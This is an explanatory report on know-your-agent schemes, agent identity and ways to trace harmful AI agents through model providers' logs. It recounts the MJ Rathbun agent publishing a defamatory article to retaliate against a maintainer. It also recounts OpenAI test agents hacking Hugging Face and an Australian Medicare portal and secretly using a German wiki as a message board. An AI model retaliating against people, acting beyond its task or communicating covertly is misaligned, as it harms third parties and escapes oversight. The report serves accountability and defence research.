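# Holding AI agents accountable: know-your-agent schemes and platform penalties for repeated harm

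## What it means to identify an AI agent and hold someone responsible

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods, writing to strangers or running code, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Before dealing with an agent, a shop, bank or website can use know-your-agent (KYA) checks to find out which person or company is behind it and what it is allowed to do. The name comes from the know-your-customer checks that banks run on people who open accounts. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots of these checks, one that Visa runs with two payment-software firms and another between J.P. Morgan and the card issuer Hyundai Card.

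The checks matter because AI agents are not legal entities, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a victim or a court needs a way to trace an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible. The paper uses the term "identity binding" for establishing who a person or company is and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. It compares this to a car licence plate, which can be traced to a driver through a registry. The link need not be public, since a registry or other intermediary could release a name only to people with a right to it. Attribution is the process, after an incident, of trying to establish which agent acted and who is responsible for it.

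### One purchase, five parties

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), gives the example of a buyer who tells an agent to get the latest book on some topic, on any platform, at the best price. Suppose the agent is a shopping assistant from a small software firm, runs on a large AI company's model, and finds a copy on a second-hand marketplace. To bring the price down, it falsely tells the seller that the buyer has already reported the listing as a counterfeit. The seller is frightened and sells the book at a loss.

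The buyer here is the user. The software firm is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that starts an agent and controls its instructions. The AI company is the model provider, which runs the model on its servers and logs each call to it. (Some papers say "deployer" or "vendor" instead.) The marketplace is the service, and the seller is the injured third party.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
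|---|---|---|
| User (the buyer) | The task, the receipt, and whatever progress the assistant displays | The message to the seller, unless the assistant shows it |
| Operator (the software firm) | The buyer's account, the standing instructions, and the agent's steps if the firm records them | The seller's loss, until somebody complains |
| Model provider | The text of each call to the model and the account that paid for it | Often the buyer's name, since the paying account is the firm's |
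| Service (the marketplace) | An account, a network address, the message and the payment | The instructions behind the message, and often whether a person or software wrote it |
| Injured third party (the seller) | A message from an account name | Everyone behind that account name |

The roles can also merge. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home is both the user and the operator, and if the model runs on the same computer, there is no model provider or outside log.

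A marketplace may be unable to tell whether a request comes from a customer or the customer's agent. Loosemore (2026) writes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, that some agents work from a browser in the cloud and sign their requests. Others work inside the customer's own browser or phone, and the service may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals as it would from the customer. Loosemore advises treating a valid login only as evidence that somebody controls the account.

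Behaviour is not a reliable way to identify an agent. A purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a human visitor, is something a bank's software would flag as fraud, but a payments executive whom Daly quotes calls it perfectly routine for an agent. Network addresses are also weak clues, because they change and several people can share one. An access token, the digital pass that lets software into an account, works only at the service that issued it, so it cannot show that an agent negotiating on one marketplace is the one that another marketplace removed last week.

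### Four questions inside the word "identity"

If the seller complains and the marketplace tries to identify the agent, it could be looking for any of several things. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) discusses this confusion. Flanagan wrote it after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, where engineers discussed how loosely existing protocols separate a piece of software from one running copy of it. Identifying an agent involves four questions that need separate answers.

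Which software is this? The answer might be the firm's shopping assistant, version 3, and every one of the firm's customers would share it.

Identifying an AI agent can mean identifying a particular instance, which is one running copy with its own user, history, memory and tools. Two instances of the same software can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker planted text that one of them treated as instructions (a prompt injection). An instance can also start sub-agents to do parts of a job, and a marketplace may then interact only with a sub-agent.

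The law decides how to divide blame for an agent's actions among the buyer, the software firm and perhaps the model provider, so a technical record alone cannot settle who is responsible. Davidovic and Tourpe describe the current legal position as unclear, because liability rules assume human intent and direct causation, and much may depend on whether the agent stayed within its authority.

A person who uses an agent grants it limited authority, a step called delegation, and the agent may pass part of that authority to a sub-agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a July paper on payments between agents, warns against confusing this authority with technical ability: "capability is not authority". The assistant's ability to send a false threat doesn't show that the buyer or the firm had permitted anything of the kind.

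Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. Flanagan observes that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to grant it. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority to act without learning the name of the person who authorized it. A bank releasing a payment mostly needs to know whether the agent is authorized. The cheated seller needs someone to claim against, and an engineer who wants to stop the false messages needs to know which instance is sending them.

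One reason to give out these answers sparingly is privacy. A person's instructions to an agent can reveal more than their visits to airline websites. In Flanagan's example, the instructions may show that a traveller has a medical condition and is going to a job interview that their current employer must not hear about. If an agent uses the same identifier across services, those services can combine what they know about its user.

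### Signatures, certificates and logs

Most schemes answer the four questions with tools that the web has used for decades. The basic one is the digital signature. The signer holds a private key, in effect a very long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, because changing even one character makes the check fail. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a trading agent must sign each transaction to prove that it controls the private key tied to its identifier. The signature proves only that the signer controls the key. A thief who copies the key can sign just as well, and the key does not contain its owner's name.

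A certificate is a statement, signed by someone whom the person checking it already trusts, that a given key belongs to a given party. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website controls its web address, but a certificate doesn't show whether the shop at that address is honest. A credential for an agent is likewise a signed statement, for example about who runs the agent or how much it may spend.

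In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) list three ways to cheat such a system. An attacker can alter an agent's identification on its way to the reader, forge one in another author's name, or attach a genuine one to the wrong agent. The encryption used for ordinary web traffic protects against alteration, and signatures protect against forgery. Misattachment is harder to prevent, because the identification has to be tied to the particular output or action. They also caution that "accuracy is not the same as verifiability", since even when all three attacks are prevented, an identification may be false because its author made a mistake.

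Logs are the records that computers keep of what they did, such as a model provider's log of calls to its model or a telephone company's record of who rang whom and when. They matter most after the event, when an investigator who finds the same identifier in the marketplace's log and the model provider's log can match the two and trace the activity back. This works only if both companies kept the records and are willing, or legally bound, to hand them over. Outsiders may also need proof that nobody has edited the logs. One engineer's draft proposal to the IETF, which is not a standard, lists independently checkable evidence among the things that today's internet protocols don't provide for agents.

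### From know your customer to know your agent

Know-your-customer rules grew out of the fight against money laundering over about thirty years. A timeline from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, starts with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and includes the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, urged banks to identify everyone who did business with them in *Prevention of criminal use of the banking system* (1988), but this was a statement of principle without legal force.

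US regulators proposed a formal "Know Your Customer" rule in December 1998 and withdrew it the following March, although many banks already ran such checks informally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules*. The federal deposit insurer alone received 254,394 comments (Murphy 2001, an update of the same report), and the overwhelming majority strongly opposed the rule. The regulators said in a joint statement, published by the OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, that most of the public's objections concerned privacy. Congress returned to the subject in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and in 2002 FinCEN and the bank regulators proposed customer-identification rules to carry it out.

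Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed IDs for AI systems in 2024, before the phrase "know your agent" became popular. The vendor RNWY traces the academic use of the phrase to a February 2025 paper by Tomer Jordi Chaffer, then at McGill University. In a policy proposal for Canada, Chaffer names know-your-customer as the inspiration and asks for a verifiable digital identity for every agent. By October 2025 the phrase also had a technical use. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes KYAPay, a protocol that puts verified identity and payment details into a single token, so that an agent can sign up with a new service and pay it in one step.

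The World Economic Forum published *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* (Ayers, 2026) in January 2026 as part of its annual meeting. Ayers wants a know-your-agent framework to establish who and what the agent is, confirm what it may do and for whom, keep someone accountable for each action, and monitor its behaviour continuously. Ayers is the chief executive of Socure, which sells identity checks, and the article carries a notice that its views are the author's alone.

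The idea of know-your-agent requirements gained authority as it was repeated. In an IMF note in April, Davidovic and Tourpe wrote that regulators should consider the implications of a shift from know-your-customer to know-your-agent requirements, and cited the Forum's article as their source. By the end of June, PYMNTS's trade-press summary, *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*, said the note called on regulators to make the shift, under a heading about what financial regulators are demanding. The note disclaims any attempt to propose prescriptive policy, and it does not necessarily represent the IMF's views.

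Other identity companies have also adopted the phrase. Vouched gave its agent-identity specification to an industry group in March 2026, and the group renamed it the Know Your Agent Operating System in April, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). *Know Your Agent (KYA)*, a glossary entry from another vendor, Persona, applies the term to any system or process that enables trusted agentic behaviour, which excludes very little. This doesn't make the idea wrong, but claims that the technology is ready deserve more scrutiny when they come from the companies selling it.

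The banking analogy holds in one important respect. Ayers argues that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as that of the person or organisation behind it, so a know-your-agent check depends on a know-your-customer check. The analogy is weaker elsewhere, because a bank's customer remains the same person for decades, while an operator can copy, alter or delete an agent in seconds. A bank can also refuse to open an account for someone without identity documents, but a website often cannot tell that it is dealing with an agent. Loosemore warns that know-your-agent checks then reach only the agents that declare themselves.

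### Three promised uses

Supporters of identification promise three practical results, and the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues works through a hypothetical case of each.

One use of agent IDs (identifiers linked to information about an agent) is finding who is responsible after an incident. In one example, a user sets up an agent to run telephone scams, and it creates sub-agents that place the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID in its record of the call. When victims complain, the police take those IDs to the model providers, perhaps with a warrant, and follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. The police might reach the same user through network addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time. A user who runs the agents privately could also avoid presenting IDs unless the telephone company required them.

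Identification is also supposed to let services penalise repeated harm. If an agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with junk, each forum can block its ID and report it, and a model provider that receives several reports about one ID can investigate and shut the agent down. Blocking an access token would stop the agent at one forum but not at the next. Blocking an ID has little effect, however, if new IDs are free and the owner can simply get another. In a Sybil attack, one person uses many false identities to escape penalties or manufacture a good reputation. Chan and colleagues cite a US fraud case over fake accounts that streamed computer-generated songs to draw millions of dollars from Spotify. A lasting penalty has to be tied to something the offender cannot easily replace, such as a legal name, a payment card or a deposit.

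The remaining use of an ID is to help verify that an agent meets safety standards before any harm occurs. A person about to pass sensitive information to a stranger's agent might want to know that nobody has planted hostile instructions in it. A trusted third party could inspect the agent's history and attach a certificate to its ID. The ID shows only that the certificate belongs to this agent, and the certificate's value depends on the inspection. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026), a working draft from the benchmarking group MLCommons and others, also treats identity and evidence of reliability as separate layers. It ties the evidence to one exact configuration, including the model version, tools, access rights and accountable owner. A change to the model, tools or access rights can narrow or void that evidence. For example, a shopping assistant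 that passes its test and then gains access to the buyer's email may need a new test, even though its identifier and owner are the same.

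## The agent that attacked a software maintainer, and an operator nobody could name

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. Shambaugh could see the agent's account name but not who operated it. The operator later came forward anonymously, but it is still unclear whether anyone ordered the attack.

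### The rejected code and the article

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. People download it about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and a maintainer then accepts or closes the request. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, so matplotlib required that any new code involve a human who could show that they understood it.

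MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. It stores all its data there, with no central server between the user and the agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). A plain text file, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality, and both the operator and the agent can edit it.

On 10 February the agent's GitHub account, crabby-rathbun, opened a pull request to make one part of matplotlib faster. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* puts the claimed gain at about 36%. The project had labelled the task "good first issue" to reserve it for beginners, and Shambaugh closed the request. He had spent longer writing up the task than the fix would have taken, because the point was to teach somebody. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile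 to accept from anyone.

The agent replied with a link to an article on its blog and the words "Judge the code, not the coder", which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the next day. The agent had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, and in about 1,100 words it argued that he had acted out of insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh says the article also presented invented details as fact. In a second post on the crabby-rathbun blog, *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent listed its next steps, including watching for Shambaugh's response and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". It later published an apology, but the article stayed up and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

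Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Ars Technica admitted the error, its reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to be angry with. Shambaugh contrasts this with the agent's attack, for which nobody had yet taken responsibility.

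### What the activity records showed

Shambaugh invited the operator to write to him, anonymously if they preferred. To keep out impostors, he asked them to include a unique key in the message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. A matching key would have shown that the writer controlled the account but, like a digital signature, would not have revealed their name.

Meanwhile Shambaugh studied the public record. GitHub displays the times of an account's comments, pull requests and code changes, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract them. Shambaugh then compiled a fuller set, in which the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. This activity lasted 59 hours, and the article appeared about eight hours after it began.

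No one person works like that, so software must have been running the account most of the time, but we can't rule out from the record that a person was involved at any particular moment. In an interview for Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that the article accounted for only an hour or two of the activity and that someone could have steered the agent for part of the period. He also tried sorting the activity by time of day, but much of it was replies to other people, so the pattern probably reflected when American users were online.

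Six days after the article, the operator anonymously posted an account of the affair, describing it as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), so it couldn't reach the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* presents this as the purpose of the switching, though it may only have been the effect.

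By this account, the operator supervised the agent very little. The agent scheduled its own work and kept a blog so the operator could read about it instead of getting messages. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. After the agent passed on the negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, then left it running for days without explaining why.

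The operator also published the SOUL.md file, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God", encourages strong opinions and free speech, and includes the line "Don't stand down". Under its one rule, the agent must not be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else is "fair game". There is no sign of a jailbreak, the kind of elaborate prompt people use to get round a model's safety training.

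### Three explanations and the evidence for each

Shambaugh gave three explanations in the last of his four posts, also available as the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The odds he gave are his personal judgement.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% | Activity day and night; research and long posts produced too fast for a person; AI-style prose with factual errors; an apology and no further attacks |
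| The operator ordered the article, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, waited six days to come forward, stayed anonymous and may have invented the whole account |
| A person wrote it, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and posed as an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack of this kind before; people often posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents |

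Much of the evidence in the top row counts only against the possibility that a human was posing as the agent. The long hours, the speed and the prose style would look the same if the operator had typed one sentence telling the agent to retaliate and then left it alone. Willison made a similar point at the time, saying that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that getting one to do it on request is trivial. The case that the agent acted without instruction therefore depends more on the operator's own account, the apology, and a personality file that would explain the behaviour without any order.

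Shambaugh also considers two versions of the autonomous explanation. The operator may have written a combative personality file and then neglected the agent, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" look human, while other lines read like AI text. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" was added to the file. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator supplied several lines and the agent changed or added others.

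The maintainer argues that exactly what happened matters little, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is a reasonable warning to other potential targets, but it works less well for deciding what the operator owes him, since ordering an attack is much worse than failing to notice one.

The public records could not settle the question because they covered only what the agent did on GitHub. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct both an agent's decisions and its actions. Anyone could reconstruct most of MJ Rathbun's actions, but reconstructing the decision to attack would have required the operator's messages, the earlier versions of SOUL.md and the agent's working notes, all of which the operator held.

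The agent's own statements were not reliable evidence. In one comment it mentioned guidance from its operator but also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself. It published a copy of SOUL.md on its blog that matched the operator's copy except for some missing lines at the end, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the match is weak confirmation. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server. This probably destroyed the best evidence.

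### GitHub's response and its rules

GitHub does not appear to have commented publicly on the incident. Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff not to delete the agent's account, so that a record would remain, and the account soon went quiet. A notice appeared on its profile that the agent would cease all activity, which suggests that the operator, not GitHub, stopped it. The blog ran on GitHub Pages, the company's free web hosting service, so GitHub hosted both the attack and the rejected code.

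GitHub's terms cover accounts like this one. Under the version that took effect on 27 April 2026, bots may not register accounts, but a person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. That person must accept the terms and provide a valid email address, and is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one. GitHub's corporate terms define a machine account in nearly the same words.

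The rule was probably the same in February, and it doesn't seem to have changed since. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), which announced the April revision, is mainly about using customers' data to train AI and lists no change to machine accounts. *Machine Account Limited to One Per User* (2026), by ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' terms, records no changes to the one-account limit up to July. The edits to the terms that ConductAtlas logged in July affected only page navigation.

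So the operator was formally responsible for everything MJ Rathbun did on GitHub. But GitHub doesn't require a real name for an individual's free account, so it may be unable to identify the operator. The email address may not lead to a human either, because the operator had given the agent its own accounts. If these included the mailbox, a complaint might have reached only the agent.

GitHub's changes in 2026 dealt with the volume of pull requests. It published its plans to help maintainers in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) on 12 February, the day after the article. By May, according to GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month*, it was introducing limits on how many pull requests a new or unknown user can make in a project. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by the time GitHub published *How pull request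 limits are cutting down the noise*. But such limits would hardly have affected MJ Rathbun, which started its attack after only one rejected request.

Shambaugh wrote that finding out whose computer runs such an agent is impossible in practice. That was true for him as a private person, but a court might have got further. Under GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data*, a valid subpoena can obtain the names, email addresses and billing details linked to an account, and the network addresses used to register it or to access it at a relevant time. Full access logs require a court order or a search warrant. GitHub warns that it may never have collected some of this information, but a network address could have led to the company that rented out the server, which might have had a payment card on file. Shambaugh's posts mention no subpoena or lawsuit, so this route remains untested,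 at least in public.

### What identification would have added

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the case in *No One to Blame* to argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangement changes. They checked OpenClaw against 20 such conditions and detected 17. They found it striking that the agent was the only visible actor, which left observers nobody else to blame. The paper draws on three public sources, including Shambaugh's own report, so it interprets the incident but adds no new evidence. The operator's missing name looks like one of the easier conditions to fix, since GitHub could ask for it.

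An agent ID of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed would have helped Shambaugh only a little, because he already knew he was dealing with an AI agent, and it used much the same name everywhere. The ID would mainly have helped other projects. If a report of the attack had been attached to it, maintainers who received the agent's code over the following days could have seen the agent's history before replying. But the operator would have had to attach the ID, and nothing in February required anyone to do so.

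Identity binding would have linked the agent to its operator, whom nobody could name. If GitHub or a registry had checked the operator's identity when the account opened, it could have contacted them on the first day and asked them to stop the agent, without making their name public. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt.

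The model providers' logs are the most interesting of the missing records because they might have shown the agent's instructions as well as the operator's name. OpenClaw keeps its memory in files that the agent has to reread each session, so the text sent to the model would normally have included SOUL.md and the operator's recent messages. The provider whose model wrote the article may therefore have had a copy of the instructions in force at the time. Earlier logs could also help show who wrote "Don't stand down". If the agent added the line, some call to a model should contain the edit, but if the operator typed it into the file by hand, it would simply appear in the next call.

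This depends on finding the right provider among several and on that provider having kept the text. (The next section describes how such a search could work.) If the operator ran a downloadable model privately for some of the work, no outside provider would have a log of that part. A log without an order to attack wouldn't prove that the operator never gave one, since the order might have gone through another provider the day before.

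If every record had survived and confirmed the operator's story, investigators would have a name and good evidence that nobody ordered the article. They could still disagree about whether the operator had been negligent. Shambaugh thought the personality file was "primed for drama". Theahura, a blogger whom he quotes, read the same file and called it a very tame configuration, with no instruction to be malicious. The operator had isolated the agent from their own data, which suggests that they foresaw some risk, at least to themselves. They had also told it to answer critics without asking, and they let it run for days after learning of the reaction. Whether this was negligent depends on how much care the law requires an operator to take toward strangers, which a later section discusses.

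## Tracing a harmful agent through the model provider's logs

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion but couldn't tell whose agents they were. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI took a week to realise that the test had spread to another company's computers.

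### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the attack log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. It then rebuilt the damaged machines and reported the incident to law enforcement. It still didn't know which model had powered the attack, or even whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or a downloadable one that no company was monitoring.

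Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the company had suspected a frontier lab (a developer of the most advanced models) because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (2026). There are several such labs, so a victim with only that suspicion wouldn't know which one to call.

The other half of the story is in a technical report that OpenAI published in August.

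| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise part of its systems | Its hacking tests are running |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, which it has contained, with the attacker unknown | |
| 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about odd activity in its own research systems and begins stopping the tests |
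| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the keys | Finds Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files and contacts Hugging Face about them |
| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The access keys (login tokens for software) connected the two investigations. OpenAI's staff found them among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account with a third company, and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the keys while dealing with its own break-in, and that its investigation had also turned up the same stranger's account and the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face therefore had a clue in its records to who was responsible, but OpenAI doesn't say in its report when anyone at Hugging Face noticed the server name or understood what it meant.

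In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own machines, but the 19 July alert did not indicate a link to Hugging Face, which emerged only when the companies compared their information. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation who said that the FBI heard of the attack well before OpenAI noticed it. OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some signals could have prompted an earlier response.

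*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the intrusion to illustrate a general problem with the evidence about harmful agents. The victim sees the agent's actions and the model provider sees its calls to the model, but the victim has nothing that identifies the provider or the account behind those calls. When a stranger complains, the provider has no quick way to find the right session (one continuous run of work, such as a conversation) among all those running at the same time.

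Investigators can trace a single incident by following records from one company to the next. But the paper warns that agents could soon cause incidents faster than people can investigate them one by one.

### A breach that only OpenAI knew about

Three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent had been given the harmless task of researching medical spending. It ran inside OpenAI without the safeguards that public models normally have, and early on 19 June, Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public data from the portal.

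OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff found it during a routine check the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

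OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reports that the prime minister still objected to how long OpenAI had taken to come forward. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also kept quiet for weeks about agents that took over a German wiki.

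By mid-August, OpenAI knew which agent had entered the portal and that the agent was its own. Services Australia knew neither for another month. Better tracing would not have shortened that delay, because a trace begins when a victim notices harm and asks who caused it. Services Australia, which apparently hadn't noticed anything, depended on OpenAI to tell it.

### Putting a marker in front of the agent

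The stolen keys were useful to the two companies because such long, unusual strings were unlikely to appear in both sets of files by coincidence. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a link on purpose. An investigator places distinctive content (a marker, or "canary" in the paper) where the agent will read it, and the model provider then searches its logs for that content.

Suppose the shopping assistant that frightened a seller with a false claim about a counterfeit report does the same to other sellers, and the marketplace's abuse team wants to know who runs it. With a seller's permission, an investigator uses that seller's account to answer one of the assistant's messages and includes a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. To reply, the assistant's software has to pass the investigator's text, including the code, to the model. The model provider's log then stores the text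 with the time and the account that made the call.

The investigator notes when the assistant read the message and adds some time before and after, because requests can wait in a queue and the two companies' clocks may differ. The investigator then sends the code and this time window to every model provider in the scheme, since nobody yet knows which model the assistant uses. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window, and one finds the code in a session under the software firm's account. That provider can warn the firm, slow down or suspend its account, or give the result to the investigator for use in a legal process.

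The search runs inside the provider, so the investigator sees nothing that other customers wrote. Unlike the IDs described in the next section, it also doesn't require operators to register their agents beforehand.

This version suits an agent that answers messages, phone calls or other incoming requests. If an agent only contacts others, the investigator has to guess where it will go and leave the marker there in advance. This is easy if the agent keeps harassing one person or works through a company's staff list in order. It is much harder if the investigator knows only the type of organisation the agent tends to target. A planted file or page can carry a trigger that records when it is opened, so the investigator knows what time to search in the logs. A wrong guess wastes effort but doesn't implicate anyone, because the marker never reaches a model.

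A match shows that a session took in the marked text, but not that the same session did the harm. If the marker is on a public page, someone else's harmless research assistant might read it within the same few minutes, so the provider would need to check what the session did afterward.

The investigator doesn't always need to plant a marker. According to the paper, any passage of the agent's input can serve as one if it is long enough to be unique within the time window. Shambaugh's comment closing MJ Rathbun's pull request might have qualified.

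### Markers made of exact text and markers made of meaning

A reference code is an exact-text marker, which the paper calls a lexical canary. The provider searches its logs for the exact text, so a single changed character can be enough to lose it. Agents often change text for ordinary reasons. A phone agent converts speech to text and may transcribe the code incorrectly. A browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model, and an agent with a long history may replace its older messages with a shorter paraphrase.

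The alternative is a semantic canary, a marker carried by meaning, which can survive a paraphrase because it doesn't depend on particular words. It could be the caller's mood or a topic the caller keeps returning to in a phone call, or the purpose or layout of a web page. The provider looks for these markers with a classifier, a program trained to estimate which of them are present in a session.

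Any single property, such as an angry caller, will appear in many innocent sessions. The investigator therefore draws several properties at random from a longer list, keeps the selection secret and works all of them into what the agent reads. The provider checks each session from the time window for these properties and reports the sessions that contain at least a set number of them.

An invented example shows how much the time window and the extra markers help. Suppose that 1,000 short sessions start every minute at one provider, which makes 1.44 million a day. Suppose also that each marker occurs by chance in 5% of sessions, and that the presence of one marker makes the others neither more nor less likely. A ten-minute window then contains 10,000 sessions. If the investigator uses five markers and the provider requires at least four, the probability that an innocent session matches is

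5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.00003.

The first term covers the five ways of having exactly four markers, and the second covers having all five.

| Rule for a match | Chance matches in a whole day | Chance matches in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The only marker is present | 72,000 | 500 |
| At least three of five | 1,668 | 12 |
| At least four of five | 43 | 0.3 |
| All five | 0.45 | 0.003 |

Requiring all five markers would miss more guilty sessions than requiring at least four, although it looks best in the table. If each planted marker has a 90% chance of reaching the model and being recognised, all five will do so only 59% of the time, while at least four will do so 92% of the time.

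Real markers tend to occur together, so false matches are more common than they would be if the markers were independent. In one of the paper's experiments, the classifier checked each session for 28 properties. In sessions where nobody had planted any, it reported 6.3 of them on average, or 22.5%. If the properties were independent, about 0.8% of those sessions would contain at least five of seven drawn markers. The measured figure was 3.8%, nearly five times as high.

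### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested both types of marker in three settings. For communication, they had a language model generate 200,000 twelve-turn conversations on everyday topics and then rewrite some of the human side's messages to include markers from a list of 30 writing habits. For the web, they planted markers in 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 untouched pages. For hacking, they had an agent built on the small downloadable model Qwen 3.5-9B try to solve fifteen practice puzzles on isolated servers. The researchers didn't contact real users or search a commercial provider's logs.

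When nobody was trying to remove the exact-text markers, the search recovered every reference code that the researchers had put into a conversation and every random identifier that they had put into a puzzle server's responses. Whether a marker on a web page reached the model depended on how the page's text was extracted. Standard extraction programs kept nearly all the visible markers that the researchers highlight. Fewer got through when a language model did the extracting, though each of those markers still survived more than 60% of the time. An investigator does better with a file name or a visible line of text than with a hidden label in the page's code, which software is more likely to discard.

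With meaning-based markers, the provider has to choose between missing some of the harmful agent's sessions and matching unrelated ones. The table gives a looser and a stricter setting for each experiment. Its last column applies the measured false-match rate to the 10,000 sessions in the invented example.

| Setting | Markers required | Marked cases found | False matches | False matches per 10,000 |
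|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, looser | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Conversations, stricter | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web pages, looser | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web pages, stricter | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Hacking puzzles, looser | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Hacking puzzles, stricter | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 180 |

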